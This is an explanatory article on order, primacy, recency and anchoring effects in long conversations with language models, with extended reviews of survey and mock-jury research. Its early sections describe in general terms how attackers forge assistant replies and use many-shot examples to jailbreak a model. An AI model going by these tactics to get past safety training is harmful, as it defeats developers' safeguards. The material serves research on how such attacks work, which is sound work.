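# Order and anchoring effects in long conversations with language models, and how attackers use them

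## How a conversation reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should follow the text it already has. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers depend on both the content of the text and its order. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) asked a model for the title of a film in which the actress Freida Pinto had a certain role, and supplied the same evidence in three orders. The model gave three different answers, and only one was right.

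Psychologists use the term "order effect" for a change in judgment that comes from the sequence of the material rather than its content. A long conversation with a model may contain dozens of messages, about half of them written by the model. This makes order effects hard to trace and gives attackers an opportunity to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

### Turns, roles and history

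A turn is one message in a conversation, from the user or from the model. A chat model usually keeps no memory from one turn to the next, so the application sends the whole conversation again every time the user writes something. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the service for its Claude models as stateless and tells programmers to send the full history with each request. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes its own text requests the same way and instructs programmers to append the model's last output to the next input. So when a user sends a twentieth message, the model receives at least 39 messages, the user's twenty and its own nineteen replies, and reads them all anew.

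Both companies now also offer to store the history on their own servers, so the programmer doesn't have to resend it. The model still has to process it, and OpenAI still charges for every earlier token in a stored chain as input. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that models read and write.) The context window is the largest amount of text a model can process at once, which limits how much history it can use. OpenAI counts the reply and any hidden reasoning toward this limit too.

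Each message has a role. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, explain the three roles that almost every chat model accepts. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds what the person writes, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. During training, the model learns to treat system text as having authority and to expect anything in user text, including typing errors and harmful requests. Training optimises the assistant text, so that text mostly shows a model following instructions and keeping within its limits. Models may well therefore rely heavily on text under the assistant label as a guide to what the assistant does next.

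But the label does not prove that the model wrote the text. According to Anthropic's guide, earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude, since a programmer can write them. *BayesBench* (2026) uses this in an experiment where a model judges whether someone behaved badly in a social dispute, with the facts arriving one per user message. In one version, the experimenters put the single word "Noted." where each of the model's replies would go. By the second fact, the model has received six messages: the instructions, a title, two facts and two "Noted." replies that it never wrote. In another version, a model answers freely between the facts, so the experimenters can compare a history with real replies to one without. An attacker with the same access can write replies in which the assistant does what it should refuse.

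A model's genuine earlier replies can also cause errors. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary conversation in which the user asked for code that used UMAP, a method of analysing data, and a few turns later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. With its earlier code still in the history, the model carried a setting from the old program into the new one, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. They use the term context pollution for errors or habits in a model's earlier replies that carry over into later ones.

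### The basic terms

A primacy effect is extra influence from what comes first, and a recency effect is extra influence from what comes last. The psychologist Solomon Asch published the classic demonstration of primacy in 1946. He described a person with a short list of adjectives, some flattering and some not, and changed only which kind came first. His subjects gave more weight to the early ones. Hämäläinen (2025) adapted the experiment for language models in *On Psychology of AI*.

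Such effects also have causes specific to language models. Most chat models read in one direction, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained two other kinds of model to recall lists. The one that worked strictly from left to right recalled the beginning of the list almost perfectly, while the one that could look in both directions showed no primacy, which suggests that primacy in chat models comes largely from their design. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found evidence of recency too, as whether a model's latest reply showed a given behaviour had more bearing on the next reply than whether earlier replies showed it.

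Anchoring is the tendency of a later judgment to stay close to an earlier value, answer or interpretation. It overlaps with primacy, but an anchor can appear anywhere before the judgment, as long as it is definite.

Sycophancy, by contrast, is agreement with an opinion that the user has voiced. *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026) describes it as a tendency to align with users' beliefs even when these are illogical or false. A model that repeats at turn ten what it answered at turn two may be sticking to its own answer, or it may be deferring to a user who was pleased with it. One way to tell is to vary the user's stance, as *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) does by testing models with a neutral user, one who agrees and one who disagrees. A verdict that stays the same with all three reflects the model's own leaning, while one that changes to match the user's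 view is sycophantic.

Another way is to leave out the user's opinion, as Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) did in *Same Facts, Different Updates*. They asked four models how strongly they would favour each of two patients for a medical resource. They then asked about the same case with one sentence of social information added, for example that one patient came from a lower-income background. They did this both with the model's first answer still in the history and without the earlier exchange. The effect of the added sentence differed reliably between the two versions in 16 of 32 comparisons, so a model's own earlier answer can alter its next one even when the user has expressed no opinion.

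Not all of this is anchoring, though. A pull towards the first answer should shrink the effect of the new sentence, but in this experiment the sentence often had opposite effects in the two versions. Gibson and colleagues suspect that models guess what the person asking wants and act on that guess. That behaviour is similar to sycophancy, so anchoring and sycophancy are harder to tell apart in practice than in their definitions.

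In-context learning is when a model picks up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). Ackerman and Panickssery give the example of translation. After a list of English words with their French equivalents, a model will translate the next English word without being told to. Each example question and its answer is called a shot.

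A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content that its safety training should make it refuse. Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a judge, often another language model, counts as successful. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If an attacker tries one request five times and succeeds once, the rate is 20% per try and 100% per request.

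### Measuring an order effect

The basic test for order effects keeps the content fixed, changes only its order and compares the answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, did this with short dialogues in which one message was vague and another clarified what the user meant. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded on 50.0% of the tasks when the clarifying message came first and 42.8% when the vague one did. For the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Lin and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence, partly because a recency effect could have contributed to the difference.

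The most obvious problem with this design is chance, since a model may answer differently when it reads the same text twice. Paruchuri and colleagues gave 18 models each question in six orders and counted a flip whenever the six answers were not all the same. Even the most consistent model flipped on 13.4% of trials. To account for chance, they sent two Gemini models the same order six times and subtracted the flips that occurred. A substantial excess remained, but they did not run this control on the other 16 models, so an unknown share of those models' flips is random.

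A change in order can also flip a model's answer without consistently favouring the start or end of the text. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models decide hard legal cases and then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Depending on the model, the verdict changed in 11% to 58% of trials. Only eight models had a significant preference for one position, three for the first party and five for the second. The rest were sensitive to order but showed no consistent preference for either position.

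In a conversation, a model may also answer before it has seen all the evidence. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, revealed clinical findings one turn at a time and let models give a diagnosis at any turn. Reordering the early findings changed 29.0% to 52.9% of outcomes, but because models could answer early, the two runs being compared often rested on different evidence. Pairs in which both runs lasted until the evidence was sufficient give a better estimate of the effect of order alone. In those pairs, outcomes differed 6.2% to 20.6% of the time for eight of the nine models (the ninth rarely continued that long).

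Average accuracy can hide these effects. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reshuffling the premises of a logic problem changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, so order effects are sometimes small. But when the experimenters added distracting statements, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, so finding them requires comparing the answers to each problem.

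Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, shows how to separate position from other influences. A small Google model, Gemma 4-e4b, read two conflicting notes, one recommending "Agile" and the other "Waterfall", two ways of running a project. One note was the older and the other the newer. Fitch wrote four versions, so that each word appeared in each position and with each label. Let *e* be the model's preference for "Waterfall", measured as a difference in log-probability. "Waterfall" comes second in versions 1 and 4 and first in versions 2 and 3, which gives

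position effect = (*e*₁ − *e*₂ − *e*₃ + *e*₄) / 4

A negative result means primacy. Any standing preference for the word "Waterfall" adds the same amount to all four terms and cancels, as does the effect of the label. Fitch found primacy under all ten wordings of the test, but its size varied about fivefold. In terms of odds, moving a word from the second note to the first multiplied its chances relative to the other word by about 1.4 under one wording and about 5.9 under another. With only 13 word pairs and one small model, the results are weak evidence about models in general, but they give a reason to distrust any single figure for a model's primacy effect.

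*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that the turns of one conversation are correlated, because each reply depends on the full history and the user's next message depends on that reply. A hundred turns from five conversations therefore carry much less information than a hundred turns from a hundred conversations.

### Place, amount and length

Suppose a model refuses a request at turn 3 and grants it at turn 60. Three things have changed together by turn 60, so we can't assume that something in the early turns caused the different answer.

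| | What it means | Why it changes as a conversation grows | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Where the material sits: early, in the middle or late | Each new turn pushes older material further from the end | Reorder the same messages |
| Amount | How many examples or hints of one kind there are | Users and attackers add more of them as they go | Swap some examples for neutral text of equal length |
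| Length | How much text there is in all | Every turn adds text, whatever it is about | Add neutral text and keep the relevant material the same |

The last test cannot change length without also changing some aspect of the relevant material's position. Neutral text added before the material moves it away from the beginning, and neutral text added after it moves it away from the end. An experimenter can try both placements and compare the results.

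### The competing accounts

Four accounts of why early turns matter make different predictions. The first is that a model behaves like a survey respondent or a juror, so human findings on primacy and recency should predict where it will fail. The second is that the model's own early answers anchor it. Lin and colleagues argue that a model settles on one reading of a vague request and then patches its answer when it ought to start again. If so, removing the model's replies from the history should help, even if every word from the user stays. The third is in-context learning, in which repeated examples set a pattern. Many-shot attacks, for instance, fill the context with examples of an assistant complying. On this account, the number of examples should matter more than their order. The fourth, which deserves to be taken seriously because it is the least exciting, is that a long attack mostly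 gives the attacker more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though the early turns had no influence on the later ones.

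## Order effects in survey research

Survey researchers were running order experiments decades before language models existed. Surveys also resemble chats. Krosnick and Presser's (2009) handbook chapter on questionnaires treats a survey as a conversation between researchers and respondents, with the questionnaire as its script, whether an interviewer or a computer delivers it.

Survey answers can change with the order of the response options or the order of the questions. A pollster who asks whether unemployment or crime is the bigger problem can name either one first, and any resulting change in the answers is a response-order effect. The pollster can also ask about crime before or after asking about the police, and any resulting change is a question-order effect. The distinction matters because the two effects seem to have different causes and to affect different people.

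### The order of the answers

For a long time researchers collected response-order effects without a theory to explain them. Some experiments found primacy, some found recency and many found no effect. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, offered an explanation based on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which is that people seldom look for the best solution when an acceptable one will do. A respondent loses nothing by giving an acceptable answer, and finding the best one in a long list takes work.

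When respondents read the options on a card, they consider the first one with a clear head and tend to think of reasons in its favour. Thoughts about the earlier options then interfere as they consider the later ones, which they also judge against the earlier ones. If they stop at the first option that seems good enough, they are more likely to choose one near the top of the list, which is called a primacy effect.

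When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each option interrupts thinking about the one before it, until the interviewer pauses after the last. Respondents have time to think about the last option and can remember it most easily, so it may well be the first one they properly consider. Because the theory holds that this first consideration is what matters, it predicts a recency effect, in which respondents favor options read later.

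Krosnick and Alwin tested only the part about reading. In the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked them to choose the three most desirable. One group of 905 people saw the usual order, and another group of 446 saw the reverse. When honesty was third on the card, 65.7% chose it, compared with 48.4% when it was third from last. Good manners fell from 26.4% at the top of the card to 10.1% at the bottom, which moved it from the fifth most popular quality to the eleventh. Being a good student rose from 6.5% at the bottom to 16.4% at the top.

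Order made almost no difference, however, when the same people chose the three least important qualities. Krosnick and Alwin suggest this was because the list was by then shorter and more familiar. They also admit that the survey did not assign the cards purely at random, since people who saw the usual order were better educated. They think this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

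The evidence on questions read aloud came later and is much more extensive. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) gathered 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*. Each question had two possible answers, and interviewers reversed their order for about half of the respondents. Recency was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments, while primacy was significant in 1.8%, no more than chance would produce. On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points by coming last.

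The shift was in the predicted direction, but most of the experiments found no significant effect, partly because their samples were too small. The average experiment had 853 respondents, or about 427 in each half, so a difference had to be nearly seven points to be statistically significant. A single experiment would usually miss a typical shift of two points, so a null result from one poll is weak evidence that order made no difference.

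Recency was stronger when the question was hard to understand (measured by word length, sentence length and number of sentences) and when the answers were complete sentences. It was weaker when the question seemed complete before the answers were offered, as when it asked how the respondent felt about President Clinton and then gave two descriptions to choose from. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that some people form an opinion before hearing the descriptions and then accept the first one that fits. If so, the weak average effect may conceal a mix of people who favour the first answer and people who favour the last.

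Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, complained that the conditions for primacy and recency were poorly specified and the findings apparently inconsistent. The Gallup data partly answer this complaint for two-option telephone questions. Even there, a question's wording and its place in the interview together explained only 17% of the variation in the size of the effect. Some of the remaining variation must be sampling error, but nobody could use these results to predict confidently which question in a new poll will be affected by response order.

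### The order of the questions

The best-known experiment on question order dates from 1948. Its two questions were whether the United States should let Communist reporters from the Soviet Union come in and report the news, and whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters do the same. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later repeated the experiment, and *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) reanalysed their results along with those of several similar experiments.

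When the question about Russian reporters came first, 57% of respondents would let them in, compared with 76% when it came after the question about American reporters. Support for American reporters fell from 83% when that question came first to 66% when it came second. (Smith's table has its column headings reversed, but his text makes the order clear.) With only 174 people in one group and 170 in the other, the 19-point rise in support for Russian reporters could easily be ten points too high or too low. It is still far larger than the typical response-order effect in telephone surveys.

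The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. People who have just said that American reporters should be free to work in Moscow find it awkward to keep Russian reporters out of Washington, and people who have just refused the Russians find it hard to insist on access for the Americans. On this explanation, the effect depends on how respondents answered the first question, not merely on having heard it. Smith calls this a conditional order effect. Nearly everyone who would admit the Russians also wanted access for the Americans, whichever question came first. Among those who would not, support for American access was 40% when that question came first and 22% when it came second. The comparison is imperfect because the order of the questions also changed who ended up in each group.

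The table gives the results of this experiment and four others that Smith reports. Most of the totals come from adding up Smith's subgroups.

| Opinion | Support when this question came first | Support when it came later | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit Russian reporters to the US | 57% | 76% | American reporters in the Soviet Union |
| Admit American reporters to the Soviet Union | 83% | 66% | Russian reporters in the US |
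| "Very happy" in general (married people only) | 34% | 42% | Happiness of their marriage |
| A great deal of confidence in major companies | 27% | 19% | Six statements about being powerless or left out |
| Abortion for a woman who wants no more children | 61% | 48% | Abortion in cases of birth defects |
| Strongly favour compulsory national service for men | 43% | 33% | The same service for women |

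The happiness question in the third row is an example of assimilation, where a later judgment moves towards earlier material. Most of the married respondents called their marriages very happy, and thinking about that seems to have made life in general look better too. The abortion question may be an example of contrast, where the later judgment moves away from the earlier material. Most people approve of abortion in cases of birth defects, and not wanting another child may look like a weaker reason by comparison.

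Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1990), in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, use the rules of ordinary conversation to explain when a specific question leads to assimilation in the answer to a later general question, and when it leads to contrast. If a friend asks about your marriage and later, in a different context, about your life, your marriage will naturally influence the second answer, which is assimilation. But if the friend asks both questions together, you will probably assume that the second is about everything else, because people don't normally ask for the same information twice. Leaving the marriage out can then produce contrast. Under this model, people who have answered several specific questions, say on marriage, work and health, take the general question as a request to sum up, so assimilation returns even where a single specific question would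 have led to contrast. Their experiment supported the model.

It might also explain why the happiness result in the table conflicts with that of a similar experiment by Schuman and Presser. Perhaps respondents in one survey took the two questions as a pair and those in the other did not. This explanation is easy to propose after the fact, and it has little support unless someone checks how the respondents understood the questions.

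The abortion result is harder to explain. If people subtract birth defects from the general question, the effect should appear among those who accept birth defects as a reason. But Smith found an equally large effect among those who rejected that reason, whose support on the general question fell from 19% to 6%. Smith suggests instead that the specific question changes the meaning of the general one. The general question may bring many reasons to mind on its own, but after a question about birth defects it seems to be about cases with no special circumstances. This can change everyone's answer, whatever they think about birth defects.

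### Who is affected, and how well the findings hold up

People with less education show larger response-order effects, as expected if these effects stem from a reluctance to do hard mental work. In the Gallup experiments, the average shift was 2.9 points for people who had not finished high school, 2.6 for high school graduates with no college, and 0.6 for people with at least some college. Difficult wording strongly affected the two less educated groups but had almost no effect on the most educated group, and age made no difference.

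As expected, fatigue also mattered, but only slightly. Each earlier question in the interview added about 0.03 points to the recency effect. Holbrook and colleagues found no such relation among the 285 experiments preceded by 20 or fewer questions, so the effect appears only in long interviews.

Laziness seems to be a poor explanation for question-order effects, because educated people are as susceptible to them as everyone else. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2020) repeated the decades-old evenhandedness and abortion experiments with 25,640 respondents in 12 countries. Both effects appeared wherever the conditions that the theory requires were present, and education did not alter their size. These effects may instead come from respondents trying to be fair or to work out what the interviewer means, both of which take some thought. The abortion effect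 also appeared in some countries where it was not expected, which is further evidence against subtraction and simple contrast as its cause.

There is only thin evidence that people with weak opinions are the easiest to sway. Smith divided respondents into seven levels of alienation and found that the statements about powerlessness reduced confidence in companies most among people in the middle, from 33% to 10%. These people may have lacked firm views and agreed and disagreed more or less at random, but they were no less educated than the others and no more likely to answer "don't know" to other questions. Smith calls this explanation plausible but unproven. In the least alienated group, confidence in companies was higher after the same statements (52% against 40%). That group had only 108 people, so the difference may be chance. If it is real, an average can understate how much individuals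 are swayed, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out.

### What surveys do about it

The standard remedy for response-order effects is to randomise the order for each respondent, so that no answer gains an advantage overall. Holbrook and colleagues recommend this to every survey organisation and note that Gallup does it but the vast majority do not. Randomising turns the bias into noise, but as Krosnick and Alwin point out, the order each person sees still distorts that person's answer. To reduce the distortion itself, they suggest shortening the list or warning people that the question is difficult and needs concentration, though they had not tested either idea. Simpler wording and shorter questionnaires should help too, but recency effects appeared even in Gallup's interviews, which averaged 18 minutes or less.

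Putting other questions between two that interfere with each other does not reliably prevent order effects. Smith cites two studies in which an earlier question affected a later one even with several others in between.

A split sample, in which random halves of the respondents get different orders, measures an order effect but does not remove it. All the question-order figures above come from such designs. Comparing the totals does not show what caused the effect, so Smith proposes asking people afterwards what they had in mind, for example which drivers they were thinking of when they judged driving standards in general. A pollster cannot try both orders on the same person, as experimenters do with a model, because the person will remember the first time.

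### Predictions for a language model

Researchers have since given survey questions to models, so it is worth settling what the human findings predict before looking at the results. One difficulty is that satisficing theory treats readers and listeners differently, and a model is a bit like both. It takes in text in a fixed order, as a listener does, but can draw on all of it when it answers, like someone holding a card. The closest match is probably to treat options in a single message as a card and options spread over several turns as reading aloud. If a model behaves like a survey respondent, then:

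1. Options in a single message should produce primacy, and the same options spread over several turns should produce recency. Primacy alone would prove little, since models that read from left to right may favour early text anyway. The prediction fails if a model favours the same end of the list in both formats.

2. Response-order effects should grow as questions get harder and shrink as models get more capable, while question-order effects should stay about the same size in weak and strong models. If capability reduces both equally, the distinction that holds for people does not carry over.

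3. With parallel questions about two rivals, coming second should raise support for the one the model likes less and lower support for the one it likes more. If support for both goes up, the model may simply be repeating its last "yes", and evenhandedness is the wrong explanation.

4. After one specific question, a general answer should move towards the specific one if the two seem unrelated. The movement should weaken or reverse if a sentence beforehand introduces them as a pair, and it should return after several specific questions. If the introductory sentence makes no difference, conversational norms are not the cause.

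5. A single related question should matter far more than a long run of unrelated ones. The shifts in the table range from 8 to 19 points, whereas sixty earlier questions of any kind would add less than two points to a response-order effect at Gallup's rate. If sixty turns of small talk change a model's answers as much as one well-chosen question does, surveys are a poor guide to long conversations.

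These predictions are about opinions. Survey respondents are not trained to refuse, so applying the predictions to jailbreaks requires assuming that a model tries to be as consistent about which requests it accepts as people are about which reporters they would admit. If so, a model that has just helped one side of a dispute should become more willing to give the other side the same help, but no more willing to grant a forbidden request on an unrelated subject.

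## Order effects in jury and courtroom research

Survey respondents mostly answer from opinions they already hold. Jurors start with almost no opinions about the case, hear two sides contradict each other and must reach one verdict, which is closer to what a model does when facts arrive over many turns. Legal systems differ on who speaks last. German law gives the accused the final word, whereas American federal courts let the prosecution answer the defence's closing argument. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) examined whether such a difference could bias a verdict in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, and found that decades of earlier experiments had produced conflicting results.

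### Verdicts as stories

The American psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors build a story of what happened and why, rather than adding up the evidence item by item. In their story model, jurors fill gaps in the story with what they know of similar events. They learn the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions and choose the one that fits their story best. A story convinces them if it is complete, consistent and plausible, and they should feel less sure if a rival story is just as good.

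Jurors who reach different verdicts tell different stories about the case, but they might decide first and make up the story afterwards. To test this, Pennington and Hastie, in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987; the journal version is usually dated 1988), made some stories easier to build than others. They played 130 students a recording of a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements from each side. The prosecution always went first. Each side's statements followed either the order of the events ("story order") or the order in which witnesses had testified ("witness order").

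Of the students, 78% voted guilty when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, and 31% did when only the defence's was. The figure was 59% with both sides in story order and 63% with both in witness order. Averaged over the other side's order, story order raised the share of guilty votes by 21.5 percentage points when the prosecution used it and lowered it by 25.5 points when the defence did.

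These effects are very large for a rearrangement of the same hundred sentences, and they make it hard to believe that the stories were mere afterthoughts. The experiment tested the effect of presenting each side's evidence more or less coherently. It doesn't show whether going first is an advantage, because the prosecution came first in all four groups.

The story model does give an indirect reason to expect one, since a story that takes shape early can influence how jurors understand what comes later. Hastie (2008) reports in *What's the story?* that a verdict is more likely when the opening statement has sketched the story that supports it. He also cites a finding that a weak defence story leads to more convictions than no defence story at all. Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other students, although the model implies that two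 good stories should have left them less sure. Pennington and Hastie admit that they had not predicted this.

### Leaning towards one side

Kurt Carlson and J. Edward Russo, then at Cornell University, tested jurors for predecisional distortion. *Understanding pretrial publicity*, by Hope, Memon and McGeorge, describes this as interpreting new evidence in favour of the party currently in the lead instead of judging it on what it proves. In the first experiment, 126 students read background facts, opening arguments and witness affidavits from a mock civil case, and another 122 received similar material, according to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*. Both students and prospective jurors distorted the evidence in favour of the side they preferred early on, as Newswise reported in *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001).

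Engel and colleagues found a related bias. Their participants first rated how much various facts would prove in everyday scenes unrelated to crime. They then read a case containing the same kinds of fact, gave a verdict and rated the facts again. In both studies, the ratings moved slightly towards the verdict, by 4% to 5% of the scale.

The same participants showed recency, although one would expect primacy if whichever side leads early gets the benefit of the doubt from then on. In the second study, 332 people read about a theft from a company safe, with the incriminating evidence first, the exculpating evidence first or the two mixed. Halfway through, the experimenters asked a random subset which verdict they were leaning towards. The table gives the estimates for that subset.

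| Evidence in the first half | Leaning towards guilty halfway | Voting guilty at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 61% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 45% |
| Exculpating | 12% | 58% |

The ranking reversed completely between the halfway point and the end. Asking the halfway question made no detectable difference to the order effect, which is evidence against the idea that stating an early verdict commits people to it. After allowing for the order of the evidence, participants who leaned towards guilty at that point later put the probability of guilt about 24 points higher than those who didn't, but they may have been more willing to convict from the start.

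Discussion among jurors doesn't seem to lock in first impressions either. JD Supra's *Account for Recency* describes research in which jurors who discussed the case before the trial ended gave relatively more weight to evidence presented afterward.

### The case for the last word

The best-known early evidence for recency is a 1972 experiment by Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli. They varied which side went first and whether the arguments ran from weak to strong or from strong to weak. According to Engel and colleagues' summary, recency was significant in three of the four conditions. Kristi Costabile and Stanley Klein (2005) found that mock jurors convicted more often when the same critical piece of incriminating evidence came from the last witness than when it came from the first.

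Engel and colleagues' first study, with 221 people, had less clear results. Participants who read the incriminating evidence first put the probability of guilt at 52%, against 64% for those who read a mixture, but the two groups' verdicts did not differ significantly.

Some researchers doubted that recency would survive in a proper trial. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, D. C. Pennington (1982; not the Pennington of the story model) argued that earlier experiments had imitated courtroom procedure poorly. His own experiment kept the structure of a criminal trial and found primacy. Other studies have found that the defence does better if it makes its opening statement early.

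Timing may explain part of the disagreement. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes a classic study by Norman Miller and Donald Campbell in which people read an edited transcript of a lawsuit over a faulty vaporizer, with each side's material in one block. The second block had more influence (recency) when a delay separated the two blocks and people judged right after reading the second. The first block had more influence (primacy) when the blocks came back to back and people judged later. Fading memory would explain the recency effect, since people would have forgotten more of the first block by the time they judged.

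### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to bring order to these findings in 1992 with a model that predicts when primacy and recency should each occur. Suppose someone holds a belief between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a defendant is guilty, and updates it after every item of evidence. Each item has a strength between 0 and 1. The rule has two parts:

favourable item: new belief = old belief + β × (1 − old belief) × strength

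unfavourable item: new belief = old belief − α × old belief × strength

Here α is the person's sensitivity to unfavourable evidence and β is their sensitivity to favourable evidence. (Hogarth and Einhorn write the strength of an unfavourable item as a negative number, which is equivalent.) Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that the stronger the current belief, the more negative information weakens it and the less positive information strengthens it.

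In this example, the starting belief is 0.5, both sensitivities are 0.5, and two opposed items each have a strength of 0.6. If the favourable item comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65. The unfavourable item's effect is proportional to the current belief, so it then takes away 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.195, which leaves 0.455. In the reverse order, the belief first falls to 0.35 and then gains 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.195, which brings it to 0.545. In both orders, the last item has the larger effect. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, two equally strong opposed items would return the belief to 0.5 in either order.

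In general, the gap between the two orders is α × β × the strength of the favourable item × the strength of the unfavourable one, here 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. The gap does not depend on the starting belief. When both items point the same way, the model predicts no order effect. The results of a 1993 test of the model, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, fit these predictions well. Recency appeared when the evidence conflicted and grew as the conflicting items moved further apart in value. It persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

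Someone who judges only at the end, rather than after each item, combines everything into one impression and adjusts once. In short, simple tasks, the model predicts primacy, because early items dominate that impression. In complex tasks, combining everything at once is too demanding, so Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to update item by item instead, which again produces recency even when nobody asks for a judgment before the end.

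A longer series of evidence has the opposite effect. As evidence accumulates, people tire and become less sensitive to each new item, so early items have relatively more influence. In the example, if sensitivity drops from 0.5 to 0.2 before the second item, the favourable-then-unfavourable order ends at 0.572 and the reverse order at 0.428, which is primacy. Recency gives way to primacy once the second sensitivity falls below about 0.38.

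This flexibility is also a weakness, because a model that can produce either effect as the sensitivities change is hard to refute unless someone measures those sensitivities separately. Deciding whether a task is simple or a series is short is also partly a matter of judgment.

In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 online participants four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence in a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of killing her sons. One group estimated the probability of guilt after every item. Their final estimates averaged 67% when the prosecution evidence came last and 48% when the defence evidence did. The other group gave estimates only after each complete set of four, and the order made no significant difference.

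The belief-adjustment model predicts the first result but not the second, since Qiao and Lagnado regard a legal case as a complex task. They suggest that people who judge a whole set at once build a story, as Pennington and Hastie proposed, but they acknowledge that their case may have been too easy to force a change of strategy. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set item by item and the last set all at once. The recency effect was no longer significant (61% against 55%), but the difference was still in the direction of recency, and 93 people are too few to show that there is no effect.

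Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if innocent. They used these answers to calculate what each participant should believe under Bayes' rule, and the participants' step-by-step judgments roughly matched the results. Bayes' rule gives the same final belief in any order if the inputs are fixed, so the order may have changed how strong each item seemed.

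Other studies give the model mixed support. José Kerstholt and Janet Jackson (1998) found recency whenever people judged after each item, but when people judged only at the end, recency appeared only if they had received background information. Engel and colleagues found recency without asking for any interim judgment, as the model predicts for complex cases. However, in 1969 Stone had mock jurors mark a tentative verdict after each side's case and found clear primacy, where the model predicts recency. Overall, the prediction for step-by-step judgments has held up better than the one for judgments at the end.

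### Anchoring by numbers

Hogarth and Einhorn describe their rule as anchoring and adjustment, which can mislead because in the more familiar kind of anchoring, one definite number shifts a later estimate toward it. The anchor in their model is the latest belief, which changes with every item, so the rule usually leads to recency.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this effect famous in 1974. They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, spun it in front of their subjects, and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Then they asked for an estimate. The median was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. In another experiment, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order.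 The correct answer is 40,320. The difference between the two groups is a pure order effect, and presumably arises because people multiply the first few numbers and extrapolate.

Irrelevant sentencing demands can influence even experienced judges and lawyers. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave legal professionals a case with a sentencing demand that should not have affected their decisions. The demand came from an irrelevant source in the first study, the participants knew it was random in the second, and they produced it themselves by throwing dice in the third. In all three studies, their sentences moved towards the demand. *Anchoring effect*, by the same researchers, describes another of their experiments, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences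 almost 8 months longer than judges who considered one of 12 months, a gap of about a third of the difference between the demands.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. However, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor. Mussweiler and Strack argue that people first ask themselves whether the anchor could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. For example, someone who wonders whether 34 months is fair will think of what makes the crime serious. More simply, people may take the number as a hint from someone who knows, though that would hardly explain why dice rolls have an effect.

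Anchoring is also weaker in some settings than the famous examples suggest. An analysis quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* found somewhat smaller effects in criminal cases than in civil ones. It also found that a counter-demand from the other side did little to reduce the effect of the first demand, and concluded that the party who starts the proceedings has the advantage. Going first may therefore help when a court has to choose a number, even if going last helps when it has to choose between two accounts of the facts.

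### From mock trials to real juries

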